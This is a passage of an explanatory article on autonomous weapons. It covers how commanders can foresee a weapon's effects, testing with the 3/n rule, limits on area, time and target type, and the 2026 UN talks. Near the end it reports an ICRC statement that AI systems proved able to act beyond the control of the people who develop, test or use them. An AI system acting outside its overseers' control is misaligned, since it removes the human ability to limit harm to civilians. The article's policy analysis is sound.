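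This judgement does not always require a forecast of the weapon's behaviour. If there are no civilians or civilian objects within the weapon's reach, a commander can know that it won't harm any, whatever it attacks. She needs to predict what it will attack only when some of its possible targets are civilian.

In combat, smoke, ruined buildings and refugees on the roads can make a weapon's test record a poor guide to what it will do. An enemy can make this worse by finding the weapon's mistakes and making them common. Suppose a weapon confuses heated metal frames with tanks. It might never meet such a frame in 100,000 tests, but an enemy who discovers the mistake could build 50 frames in a week and put them next to houses. The 3/n rule would not apply, because the enemy has changed the mix of cases.

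Still, some conditions are much harder to change than others. A ship's defences may operate for only a few seconds against objects flying towards the ship at 1,000 km/h, and few civilian objects could be mistaken for such targets. The argument therefore supports banning autonomous weapons only in uses where a commander can neither forecast nor limit their effects.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on those that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. A soldier can become an unlawful target within a second by dropping a rifle and raising both hands,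 so a forecast made at launch is of little use. The ICRC also worries that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire these weapons.

### Limits on area, duration and targets

The GGE on LAWS draft suggests limiting the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and how many attacks it may make by itself. Such limits let a commander control the conditions in which the weapon is used instead of having to know how it would behave in all possible conditions.

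A loitering weapon is a drone that circles until its sensors find something that matches a target description, then dives into it and explodes. A commander might give one ten minutes to find an enemy warship on the open sea, and restrict it to within 5 km of a chosen point. Her radar shows no civilian vessels within 20 km of that point. A fast civilian boat travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 km in ten minutes, so none can reach the search area in time. The weapon won't hit a civilian vessel even if it attacks the first vessel it detects.

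Another commander allows the weapon ten hours over a town to find a military truck. If 2,000 different civilian vehicles pass under it each hour, it will have 20,000 opportunities to make a mistake. If its chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target is e, and the mistakes are independent, then the chance of at least one mistake among N vehicles is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

The weapon can attack only once, so this is also the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle if no real target appears. The table adds a ten-hour mission over the sea, during which two civilian vessels enter the area each hour, and a ten-minute mission over the town:

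| Mission | Civilian vehicles or vessels it sees | Chance of a mistaken attack if e is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a mistaken attack if e is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, ten minutes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Sea, ten hours | 20 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Town, ten minutes | 333 | 3.3% | 96% |
| Town, ten hours | 20,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |

These invented numbers illustrate how the limits work. For the short mission over the sea, the commander doesn't need to know e. To reduce the risk to 1% for the long mission over the town, e would have to be about 1 in 2 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take a test with 6 million civilian vehicles and no mistakes, and the result would apply only to towns with similar traffic.

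A time limit is useful partly because a commander's information becomes outdated. In ten hours, a boat travelling at 60 km/h could arrive from 600 km away, so the radar picture at launch would show her little about which vessels the weapon will meet. Reducing the mission to ten minutes helps a great deal in the town too, but it can't make the error rate irrelevant, as it does at sea, because the civilians are already there.

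Even if the weapon correctly identifies a military truck in the town, the truck might be outside a school at the end of lessons. To judge proportionality, the commander has to consider who could be near the truck at any time in the next ten hours, on any street in the area.

Limiting the types of target also reduces the risk that a target's legal status will change between launch and strike. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target when the commander launches the weapon but not when it strikes. A tank will probably still be a lawful target, although its crew could surrender.

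Even when a weapon's area and running time are limited, its commander has to predict some things. If she limits it to ten minutes over a stretch of sea, she still has to trust that her radar hasn't missed a small fishing boat, and that the weapon will stay in its area and stop on time. Engineers can test navigation and a timer more easily than the ability to recognise every kind of vehicle, but the tests should include enemy jamming of satellite navigation.

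The limits must also stay fixed during the attack. Under the draft, states should therefore ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. They should also have a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it disable or destroy itself.

### Soldiers, testing and enemies

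Soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, misunderstand orders and sometimes commit crimes, and they can't always explain why. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) considers the problem of explaining AI alongside the limits of human deliberation. If an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same operation, it seems wrong to reject it for being imperfectly predictable. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm.

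This is a good objection to demanding perfect predictability, but armies limit soldiers' freedom too. They assign soldiers areas, restrict when they may fire, and expect them to report what they find, so limits on autonomous weapons would be a familiar precaution.

Machines can also fail together in a way that soldiers usually don't. Waymo's taxis did this in a milder form when they held up drivers during the power cut. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of making a wrongful attack on any given day. On a typical day, there will be zero, one or two wrongful attacks. If 1,000 copies of a weapon share a software fault that appears on one day in 1,000, there will usually be no wrongful attacks, but on the day the fault appears there could be 1,000. The average is the same, but a commander has much less chance to notice the software fault and stop the other attacks.

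Testing can widen the range of conditions in which a commander can rely on a weapon. The ICRC wants to keep a requirement for tests in "realistic and variable" environments. At the September talks, transcribed in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Australia also wanted the draft to specify realistic simulations. If a weapon has performed well in snow, among burning buildings and against many kinds of decoy, it would be unreasonable to restrict it as tightly as one tested only in a desert.

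But tests can't include tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet, and software updates can make old results misleading. Under the draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon chooses targets or what effects it is expected to have. The best response to good test results is therefore to relax particular limits, such as a ban on operating in snow, while still limiting how much harm the weapon could do if the tests missed something.

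A weapon that its user can predict may also be easier for an enemy to predict and counter. But the user needs to know what area the weapon will stay in and what it won't attack, while the enemy wants to know where it will be at a particular moment and how to fool it. The weapon can search its area in a random order without leaving it, and the user can keep the area's boundaries secret.

This doesn't remove the conflict entirely. An enemy that learns a drone searches for only ten minutes can hide its tanks until the search ends. If the drone attacks only tanks, the enemy can move its soldiers in ordinary trucks. The limits that protect civilians therefore also make the weapons less effective, which is one reason a government might accept them for its own forces but not want a treaty to require them.

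### Where the UN talks stand

By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The experts agreed on a final report on the night of 4 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. It adds that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement over these weapons.

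Similarly, the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons required tests to show that the weapons would work as expected against opponents who adapt. It also required the weapons to complete attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. So the disagreement seems to be at least as much about who sets and enforces the rules as about whether commanders need to foresee a weapon's effects.

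Other states also interpreted the September report in very different ways:

- Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs. It still wanted to use the report as the basis for a treaty.
- Türkiye said, in a United Nations transcript of the final day, that the text creates no new legal obligations and shouldn't require constant direct human control of a weapon.
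- Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how its people control these weapons.
- Britain and China welcomed the report and called for a new mandate that could win broad support or consensus, without asking for a binding treaty in those statements.

The definition of an autonomous weapon was also hard to settle. On the final day, the chair distinguished between a specific group of targets, such as a formation that personnel have identified, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses what to attack. A weapon that chooses within a category still counts as autonomous. The distinction matters for forecasting because a commander who has identified a formation knows a lot about what the weapon will strike, while one who has only specified "tanks" may not know which tanks are in the area.

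In November, the convention's member states met to decide what to do next. They must decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, formally proposed negotiating a treaty. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate".

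The agreement of 21 November gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, noting that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee. It again asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and said its concerns had grown during 2026 as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

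Until states agree on a treaty, the general laws of war apply, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks. But each government largely decides for itself how much evidence its commanders need before they can say they foresee a weapon's effects.
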